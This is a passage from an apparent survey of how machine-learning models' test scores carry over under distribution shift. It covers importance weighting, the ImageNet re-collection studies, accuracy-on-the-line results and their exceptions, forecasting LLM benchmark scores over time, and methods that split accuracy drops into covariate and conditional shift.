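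The assumption about doctors' decisions is doubtful here, because doctors may order a troponin test based on how a patient looks or what the patient tells them, which features such as demographics, admission details and unit type may not capture. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened under conditional shift. But when overlap was poor, their method had the lowest bias and root mean squared error of the methods compared.

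### Weights in training

The same weights can also be used in training, where they change the model instead of its score. Whether this helps depends largely on whether the class of models is well specified, meaning that it contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes.

Suppose the outcome is the square of the input, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A straight line cannot fit the curve everywhere. The best line for the training inputs is 2x − 2/3, and the best line for deployment is 3x − 13/6. In deployment, the training line has an average squared error of 0.089, which is 16 times the deployment line's 0.0056. Weighted training would find the deployment line. If the model class also contains quadratic functions, it contains the true curve, and weighted and unweighted training both find it with enough data.

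Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, attribute this distinction to Shimodaira, who studied models with a fixed number of parameters. They extend it to kernel ridge regression, which can fit a much wider range of functions. Without weights, the method converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be poor for deployment if the function class is misspecified. They also show that the method can converge faster with clipped weights than with exact weights if the clipping limit is well chosen.

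Large neural networks can be nearly well specified because they can fit so many functions. Gogolashvili and colleagues report that when Byrd and Lipton (2019) weighted classes differently in training, the weights affected the network early on, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. One reason is that the training losses are then close to zero, so multiplying them by 0.625 or 2.5 makes little difference. Xu and colleagues (2021) later helped explain the fading theoretically but also found some benefit from weights.

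Weights are still needed for scoring. Even a model that has learned the true relation may err more on some inputs than others, for instance because their outcomes are harder to predict, and its average error then depends on the mix of inputs.

Errors in the weights also affect a model trained with them. Cortes and colleagues (2008) prove that for a family of kernel methods, the change in the model's loss on any case is at most a constant times the distance between the correct and estimated weights. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves a finite-sample bound for doubly robust training. One term in the bound is four times the error in the weights multiplied by the error in a preliminary model of the outcomes, so a small error in one can partly offset a large error in the other. The bound assumes that the model class is well specified.

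To handle large numbers of features, Jiao and colleagues train a network to compress the inputs, estimate weights for the compressed inputs, and then train a weighted classifier on them. If the compressed inputs keep everything relevant to the outcome, how fast their error bound shrinks with more data depends on the number of compressed features instead of the original number. With 100 features compressed to five, and moderately smooth functions (an index of 2 in their formula), halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data instead of 2⁵² times. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. But compression can discard relevant information and so create conditional shift, and their general bound includes a term for this.

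Fang and colleagues build on a method that re-estimates the weights throughout training, using the network's current internal features or losses. Earlier versions solved the full matching problem for every small batch of data. The new version typically takes a single step from the previous weights, so training is much faster, with equal or better accuracy. It can also correct for conditional shift, because it uses a small labelled sample from the deployment distribution.

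## Experiments: whether scores and rankings carry over

In theory, a model's deployment error can have almost any relation to its test error, but in experiments with many models the relation has usually been much more regular. When researchers replace the test cases with new ones, accuracy often falls by several points while the models stay in nearly the same order. This pattern sometimes fails, and in some experiments the models that score best on the test do worst afterwards.

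### Rebuilding two image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes). Researchers had used both heavily for almost ten years, and many people suspected that tuning models against the same test images for so long had inflated the scores.

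The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers labelled them, a job paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected photos that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 photos and picked out those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each photo, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers chose 10,000 new photos so that the selection frequencies within each class were about the same as in the original set.

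Every model did worse on the new tests. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Sampling error was only about one point. The ranking, however, hardly changed, as these ImageNet models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
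| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well. In percentages, new accuracy is about 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet. Both slopes are above 1, so differences between models were larger on the new images. The most recent models lost the least accuracy. If tuning against the old images had been the main problem, they should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder for the models, although they could not rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

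They built two other ImageNet tests from the same pool of Flickr photos. All three had correct labels and differed only in how the researchers used the selection frequencies.

| Photos chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

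The choice of rule changed average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the spread among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. How high models score on a test can therefore depend heavily on a data-cleaning decision that few users of the score will hear about.

### How noisy matching made the new test harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), traces most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photo is. Unlike the Flickr candidates, the original ImageNet photos had already passed a quality filter. A Flickr photo that eight out of ten workers pick is therefore more likely than an ImageNet photo with the same result to be a mediocre photo that scored well by chance.

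Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If someone flips 10,000 fair coins ten times each, about ten of them will land heads every time. Those ten have the same results as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

To check, the researchers showed each new photo, and each photo in a sample of the original ones, to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones, although the earlier measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. The researchers then used importance weighting to match the new photos to the original selection frequencies, which reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Selection frequencies from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so they also estimated the remaining bias. A standard correction called the jackknife, which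 recomputes the result with one worker left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

The same bias can affect any evaluator who reweights data by a feature measured with error, such as topics assigned by an unreliable classifier. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the bias with a simple model in which matching with n workers per photo produces a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered one. For one choice of the model's parameters, the intended distribution's share is n/(n + 4), so with ten workers per photo, 29% of the matched set would come from the unfiltered distribution.

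The correction changes the estimated drop in accuracy but gives little reason to doubt the ranking. Reducing the noise raised the adjusted accuracy of every model.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under many other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, each on data from one distribution, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from that distribution and on cases from a shifted one. They then plotted each model as a point, with its test accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted cases on the vertical axis.

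Both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value z for which that share of a standard bell curve lies below z, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Without this rescaling, a straight line eventually predicts impossible accuracies. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula above predicts a negative accuracy on the new test for any model below 43% on the old one.

On the probit scale, the points often lie very close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

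| Test data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The new ImageNet test of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
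| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. On several of these datasets, training a model for longer, giving it more data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not away from it.

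In these experiments, accuracy on the shifted data was often far below test accuracy but still easy to predict from it. The theoretical bounds do not imply this, because a bound that adds a distance to the test error can make deployment error predictable only when the distance is small enough to keep the two errors close.

### Why the points might form a line

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the classifier's accuracy is

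Φ((s − m)/√(v + 1)).

Its probit is (s − m)/√(v + 1), a linear function of skill. The same is true on a second test with a different m and v, so the two probits are linear functions of each other. Since classifiers differ only in skill, they rank the same on both tests. The two models in the running example don't fit this description because the rival is worse on short questions and better on long ones, so a single skill number for each model can't describe how they compare.

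Miller and colleagues derive a line from the geometry of the inputs instead. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the inputs in each form a round cloud in d dimensions. The clouds have standard deviation σ and are centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ of length 1 then has a test accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift moves the centres to αμ + βΔ and its opposite, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. The new accuracy is Φ((αθ·μ + βθ·Δ)/(γσ)), so

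probit of shifted accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of test accuracy + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ that was chosen without knowing it, so the last term is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most

(β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

All such classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a test accuracy of 97.7% becomes 91.9%, and 84.1% becomes 75.8%.

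The derivation also suggests that the line should fail when a shift changes the shape of the clouds, or when a classifier has learned something about Δ, for instance from other training data. Miller and colleagues tested the first case by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that it varied most in the directions in which the images vary most.

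### A line preserves the order but not the level

If accuracy after the shift rises linearly with test accuracy, the predicted ranking of models stays the same. To predict a model's actual accuracy after the shift, an evaluator also needs the line's slope and intercept, which differ from one shift to another and can't be calculated from test scores alone.

In the running example, the original model has a test error of 10% and a deployment error of 17.5% from the new mix of questions. Suppose its developer has a successor with a test error of 5% and believes that both models lie on the same line. The original model gives one point on that line, but many lines pass through that point, so it alone doesn't determine the successor's deployment error.

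| Slope on the probit scale | Predicted deployment error of the successor |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 1.5 | 7.0% |

Deployment labels for a second model would determine the slope if the two models' test accuracies were far apart. With nearly tied models, the estimate would be mostly noise. Later researchers found that the rate at which two models agree often follows a similar line, which offers a way to estimate the slope without deployment labels.

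A high R² is also of limited help in choosing a model, because it describes hundreds of models, from poor to excellent, while a buyer usually compares a few good ones with similar scores. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the original ImageNet test and tied on the new one. In the running example, the rival model is 3.5 points ahead of the original in deployment, even though its test error is slightly higher and any rising line would put it slightly behind.

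Models with different training data may not share a line. In the wildlife experiment, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10 and lost less accuracy on the re-collected test. When models fall on different lines, ranking them by test score can put them in the wrong order.

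### When better test scores go with worse results

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues report is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue in an image, and the shifted data come from a hospital that contributed no training images. Among models with a test accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

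Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the ranking of models on Camelyon17 can reverse at the new hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher test accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions from all ten networks. Test accuracy was then nearly constant while accuracy at the new hospital varied widely, as in an earlier large study that had reported no trade-off.

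The differences in test accuracy among these versions were small. To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with test accuracy up to a point and then fell. Developers would not normally train models this way, but with standard training methods the researchers also found, to varying degrees, that higher test accuracy went with lower accuracy after the shift on four of five other datasets. On two of them, a set of bird photos and a set of scientific papers to classify by title, the version with the best test score was often not the best after the shift. In those cases, a developer who stopped training when the test score peaked would release a version that performs worse after deployment than another they could have chosen.

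Reversals like this can happen when a cue that helps on the test misleads in deployment. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photos in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 80% of the time everywhere, while the background does so 95% of the time in the test and 20% in deployment. A model that uses only shape scores 80% on both, while one that uses only the background scores 95% on the test and 20% in deployment. Among models that use the background on some photos and shape on the rest, each extra point on the test comes with a four-point drop in deployment.

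Misleading cues alone do not always reverse the ranking. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the correct label. With clean labels, networks that did better on the test also did better after the shift. The relation turned negative when the researchers randomly mislabelled images with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every label. It stayed positive but was weaker for networks that had not memorised all the noisy labels. In an experiment with coloured digits, the relation was also positive at low levels of label noise and negative at high levels.

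Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that a model can memorise wrong labels only by using features unrelated to the task, which they call nuisance features. Each one has little effect, but a shift can change many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a case a score of 10, any positive score counts as "yes", and each nuisance feature has a weight of 1. The shift lowers each of these features by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier uses four nuisance features, the shift almost never changes the answer to "no". With 25 it does so 69% of the time, and with 100 almost always. In their simulations, more training data raised test accuracy but, when labels were noisy, lowered accuracy after the shift. The satellite experiment used random errors in half the labels, which is an extreme case, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

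### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

The choice of benchmarks could also explain the straight lines. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular robustness benchmarks omit the shifts that matter most, in which a misleading cue stops predicting the right answer or starts predicting the wrong one. If the cows in the shifted photos still stand on grass, a model that relies on grass keeps its high score. A straight line on such a benchmark doesn't show that the model would recognize cows on a beach.

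A benchmark's average can also hide cases on which models with higher test accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe a method of searching shifted data for groups of related cases on which the line fails. In widely used benchmarks, they found groups, some containing more than half of the shifted data, in which higher test accuracy predicted lower accuracy after the shift. Suppose each extra point of test accuracy adds one point of accuracy on 70% of the shifted cases and subtracts one point on the other 30%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.4 points, so the benchmark appears to have no trade-off, but a user whose cases all come from the 30% would get the most accurate results from the model with the lowest test accuracy.

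Because the method looks for groups where the line fails, its results don't measure how often a real deployment consists mainly of such cases. They do make a good overall fit weaker evidence that the ranking will be reliable for a particular user. An evaluator who knows which kinds of cases a user will send can check the ranking on each kind separately.

### Forecasting the next period from dated results

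One of the most direct tests of whether language models' scores carry over is to hide the most recent results and try to predict them from older ones. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) did this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, using 12 datasets of dated cases, including patents, court decisions, news questions and software vulnerabilities. They ran 13 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 19 models to compare. For each year or month, they predicted each model's score using only its scores on cases from earlier periods.

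A benchmark normally reports one average over all its cases, regardless of date. Thomas and colleagues compared this pooled average with several alternatives. The simplest uses only the latest period. Another, exponential smoothing, averages all past periods but gives recent ones more weight. A third, Chronos-2, is a neural network trained to forecast time series.

| Forecast | Mean error, yearly | Mean error, monthly |
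|---|---|---|
| Pooled average of all past periods | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest period only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Forecasting from only the latest period, instead of the pooled average, cut the mean error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. This was a gain of about one point or less, because the pooled average was usually close already. Older results were worse predictors, and the largest errors increased most with the age of the results. Scores did not always fall over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were worse at matching citations to sources for more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news.

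The improvement was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. Across 28 models and problems from May 2023 to April 2025, forecasting from the latest month instead of the pooled average reduced the mean error from 15.5 points to 8.5, or by 45.1%. Memorisation could explain some of this, since a model may have seen older problems in training. But the reduction was still 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training cutoff, for both the forecast and the predicted month.

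Much of the remaining 8.5 points may be sampling error. The benchmark has 1,055 problems over 24 months, or about 44 a month. If a model solves half of all problems and nothing changes over time, its scores on two random samples of 44 will differ by about 8.5 points on average. More problems per month might therefore improve these forecasts more than a better forecasting method would.

### Choosing a model from dated results

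Old results can also lead to the wrong choice of model. In one of the 12 datasets, models sort scientific papers into categories by title. The pooled average put Llama-3.1-70B first in all 11 years the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in ten of them. The Llama model had been ahead on older papers, and those still dominated the average.

Across all the datasets, yearly forecasts from the latest period or from Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than the pooled average did. They also roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model. With monthly data, Chronos-2 still led to better choices than the pooled average, but the latest month alone led to worse ones, even though it predicted the scores more accurately than the average did.

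This is possible because some forecasting errors are the same for every model. If next month's questions are harder and every forecast is five points too high, the predicted ranking doesn't change. Thomas and colleagues removed this shared error and measured what was left. For monthly forecasts, the latest month's advantage over the pooled average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2's shrank from 38.2% to 23.3%. So the latest month mainly helped predict how hard the next month would be for all the models. A single month also contains fewer cases than the whole history, which makes small differences between models harder to distinguish from noise.

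In this retrospective experiment, the researchers ran recent models on cases dating back as far as 1999. Many of the "future" periods they predicted were therefore over before the models existed, and text from those periods may have been in the training data. Each forecast also covered only the next period within the same task. It could allow for gradual changes in patents or court decisions, but not for users who start bringing a different kind of work to the model. The forecasts needed at least five years or 12 months of graded results, which the developer of a new product does not have.

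## Experiments: whether inputs or outcomes cause the drop

Reweighting a test can correct only the covariate term, the part of a drop in accuracy that comes from a new mix of inputs. That term accounts for 7.5 of the 12.5 points in the running example, but often for a much smaller share of the large drops that researchers have measured in tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census records). Its estimated size also depends on the method used to measure it, and measuring it is harder when test and deployment have few inputs in common.

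### Comparing errors on shared inputs

The two-term split relies on the hybrid Σ Q(x) e(x), the old errors on the new inputs, which nobody can calculate if some deployment inputs never occur in the test. If they occur rarely, a handful of heavily weighted test cases determine the result. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing errors on a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both P and Q:

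S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

The gap then splits into three terms:

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [S(x) − P(x)] e(x) + Σ S(x) [e′(x) − e(x)] + Σ [Q(x) − S(x)] e′(x).

The common-input term, the sum containing S(x) − P(x), is large when the inputs that both distributions share are harder than the typical test input. The new-input term, the sum containing Q(x) − S(x), is large when the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the test. Both terms measure covariate shift. The middle sum is the conditional term, averaged over shared inputs instead of deployment inputs.

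With equal numbers of labelled cases from each side, the estimate takes four steps.

1. Average the model's loss on the test cases and on the deployment cases.
2. Train a domain classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from deployment.
3. Weight each test case by that probability, and each deployment case by the probability that it came from the test.
4. Compute the two weighted average losses. They estimate the old and the new errors on S, and subtracting neighbouring averages gives the three terms.

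These weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. In the earlier example, legal questions make up 0.1% of the test and 5% of deployment. With these weights, each legal question counts about twice as much as any other question, compared with about 53 times as much in an importance-weighted average.

In the running example, 68% of the shared distribution is short questions. The common-input term is 2.9 points, the conditional term 3.2 and the new-input term 6.4, which again add up to 12.5. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 25% of the rise in error, compared with 40% under the two-term split. These percentages can be compared only between studies that use the same split. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two covariate terms is somewhat arbitrary but report that other reasonable choices of S led to similar conclusions.

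### Five drops taken apart

| Case (drop in accuracy, in points) | Common-input term | Conditional term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, trained only on people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
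| Satellite images, trained to make old and new images look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the West Virginia model, which lacked data on education, conditional shift caused about three quarters of the drop. The standard error of the conditional-shift term was about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The common-input term was barely larger than its standard error of 0.7. An evaluator who had reweighted the West Virginia test to match Maryland's population would have missed most of the loss.

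The two age cases test the method. Cai and colleagues created them by changing only which ages the model saw in training, so the conditional term should be zero, and the estimates are within one standard error of zero. The two cases needed different fixes. When the training data contained nobody over 25, collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were included but too rare, reweighting the existing training data raised it from 69% to 80%.

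For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues described each input by the network's internal features. The network learned from images taken before 2013 and then classified images from 2016 onwards. With ordinary training, nearly all of the drop came from covariate shift. They then trained a network to produce features that a domain classifier could not tell apart. This cut the two covariate terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the conditional term rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total drop barely changed. Zhao and colleagues had constructed an extreme theoretical example of this failure.

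### How often conditional shift dominates in tabular data

A few cases can't show which kind of shift is more common. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the three-term split on a larger scale and built a benchmark, WhyShift, from the results. The paper used five datasets. Three contain US census data and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes and whether a traffic accident is severe. Most of the shifts are between states or cities, and some are between years.

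For each pair of places or years, the researchers took the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and split its drop in accuracy by cause. They report on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They say in their introduction that conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs, but the figure in their detailed results is 87%. Conditional shift caused more than 60% of the drop in 70% of pairs.

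These figures cover only large drops, so conditional shift may matter less in the many cases where accuracy barely changes. The pairs also overlap, since one state can appear in dozens of them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of treating covariate shift as the default.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the reason. Whether someone earns more than $50,000 depends on the local economy, which the income data's nine features do not describe. But a photograph usually contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, so its correct label seldom changes. The researchers expect the same of text. That seems reasonable for a question with a fixed answer, but less so for a request whose best answer depends on facts about the user that the request leaves out.

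The problem hardly appeared in earlier tabular benchmarks, which researchers use to compare a model's performance across demographic groups. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group in each of five such benchmarks and tested it on the smallest. They then calculated the percentage by which its error exceeded the lowest error that the same kind of model could reach if trained on the smallest group itself. If the two errors were 20% and 16%, the excess would be 25%. The excess was small on all five benchmarks, which suggests that the relation between features and outcomes was much the same in both groups. It was much larger in several of the new settings.

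### Conditional shift and the ranking of models

The researchers also trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each and checked whether test accuracy predicted accuracy after the shift, as it does well for many image datasets. They chose seven shifts to show a range of patterns.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy | Share from conditional shift | R² between test and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
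| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
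| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The relation was closest in the two cases where covariate shift dominated, one of which the researchers created artificially by changing the mix of ages. Among the other five, a larger share of conditional shift did not mean a weaker relation. The taxi data had the largest share and the highest R² of the five, while the accident data had the smallest share and almost no relation. These seven hand-picked shifts support the broad contrast between the first two cases and the other five, but not a rule for predicting R² from the share of conditional shift.

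The algorithms ranked differently from shift to shift, even when the task and the training state stayed the same. This finding is more practical for a buyer because it means that a model that had held up best in one new state was not a safe choice for another.

### Does covariate shift predict conditional shift?

If conditional shift is often large and deployment inputs cannot reveal it, even a rough estimate of its size would help an evaluator. Jin and colleagues looked for a way to estimate it using social science experiments that many research teams had repeated. They drew on two such projects, with 680 studies covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Because the outcomes at every site are known, they could treat one site as the test and another as deployment, and then check any forecast.

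Reweighting participants to match the other site did not make the results agree. Confidence intervals computed this way contained the other site's result less often than they should have, because they allowed for sampling error but not for conditional shift. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lu and others in which covariate differences explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

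But Jin and colleagues found that the size of the covariate shift was usually an upper limit on the size of the conditional shift, though only when both were put on a standardised scale. Using this limit to widen the intervals made them much more reliable.

A model of random shifts, which Jin and colleagues use to interpret the pattern, reconciles these seemingly conflicting findings. In a simple version, the population consists of many small groups, and moving to another site multiplies the size of each group by an independent random factor. The average of any quantity then moves by a random amount whose typical size is δ times the quantity's standard deviation. Because δ is the same for every quantity, an evaluator can estimate it from the covariates and apply it to quantities that nobody has measured at the new site.

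The running example shows why reweighting can still achieve little. The loss on a question is the sum of a part predicted by its length, either 5% or 30%, and a remainder. In the test, the predictable part has a standard deviation of 10 points and the remainder 28 points. The covariate term is the change in the average of the predictable part, and the conditional term is the change in the average of the remainder. With the same δ for both, the conditional term would typically be 2.8 times as large as the covariate term, so correcting for length would remove only a ninth of the expected squared difference between test and deployment error. Covariates that only weakly predict the outcome can be a good measure of how much the world has changed and still be nearly useless for correcting the result.

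The shift in the example fits the pattern. The covariate term is 7.5/10 = 0.75 standard deviations, and the conditional term is 5/28 = 0.18. But the limit is very loose as a forecast. It allows a conditional term of up to 0.75 × 28 = 21 points in either direction, so the deployment error could be anything up to 39%. A single feature also gives a poor estimate of δ, which averaging over many features would improve.

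### Where the regularity could fail

The random-shift model assumes that sites differ in many small, unrelated ways that nobody chose. Deliberate matching breaks this assumption. If an evaluator builds a test with the same mix of lengths and topics as deployment, the measured covariate shift will be close to zero by design, but the conditional shift may be no smaller. Closer matching would therefore make the limit more misleadingly small.

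One large, specific change can also break it. When the clinic in the flu example starts counting more conditions as complications, we can't estimate the size of that change from the mix of patients.

The evidence also comes from an unusually orderly setting. Teams that repeat an experiment try to follow the same procedure, whereas users of a new product choose their own inputs and may change their behaviour in response to the product. The regularity is a promising starting point for such cases, but it would need to be checked with product users.

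### Finding the people for whom a model got worse

An average drop in performance can hide a much larger drop in a subgroup of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT, a framework that searches for such subgroups. The user first sets the minimum subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable increase in error.

SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift has caused an unacceptable increase for any subgroup of that size, and separately whether conditional shift has. It uses one part of the data to find a likely subgroup and the rest to test it, so that a chance fluctuation is not mistaken for a real increase. If a test finds a subgroup, SHIFT checks whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the increase.

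In one of their cases, a model trained in Nebraska predicts who has public health insurance in Louisiana, the same pair of states Liu and colleagues used. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT linked the drop to demographic variables. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with updating it only for the affected subgroup and only on those variables. They scored each version by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it. The original model scored 69.2%, the fully retrained one 73.0% and the targeted one 74.8%. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the difference between them is at most weak evidence that the targeted update is better.

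The other case is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the same variable, the number of emergency department visits, for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the subgroup drop from covariate shift was no longer significant.

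So part of the apparent difference between patients came from how the hospitals processed their data. Comparing how the hospitals computed each feature could have revealed this before release, without any outcome data from the new hospital.

SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when a statistical test fails to rule it out, and with little data the test may rule out almost nothing. SHIFT can also miss real shifts. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each side, it detected a conditional shift confined to a small subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two existing methods.

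### Explaining past shifts and forecasting new ones

All of these methods need outcomes from both sides of the shift to separate conditional from covariate shift. Singh and colleagues, for example, had labelled data on about 6,500 patients at the new hospital. An evaluator has no such labels before release, so the methods can be applied only to earlier shifts, such as the one after the previous release or at the last hospital to adopt the model. Jin and colleagues' intervals can be computed for a site whose outcomes are unknown, but the evidence for trusting them comes from sites with known outcomes.

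Past shifts can still inform a forecast, but only if the coming shift resembles them. Suppose the conditional term added 1 to 6 percentage points to the error in each of several earlier releases of the model in the running example. The evaluator could then forecast an error of 18.5% to 23.5% instead of 17.5%, and this range would include the true error of 22.5%.

Liu and colleagues found that a feature that reduces the drop in one place may not do so in another. To learn why their income model lost accuracy in Puerto Rico, they fitted one model to Californian outcomes and another to Puerto Rican ones, and looked for people whose predictions differed between the two. Many were graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added each person's proficiency in English to the data. The drop in accuracy shrank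 from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same feature made no significant difference when they moved from California to South Dakota.

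## Experiments: estimating accuracy without deployment labels

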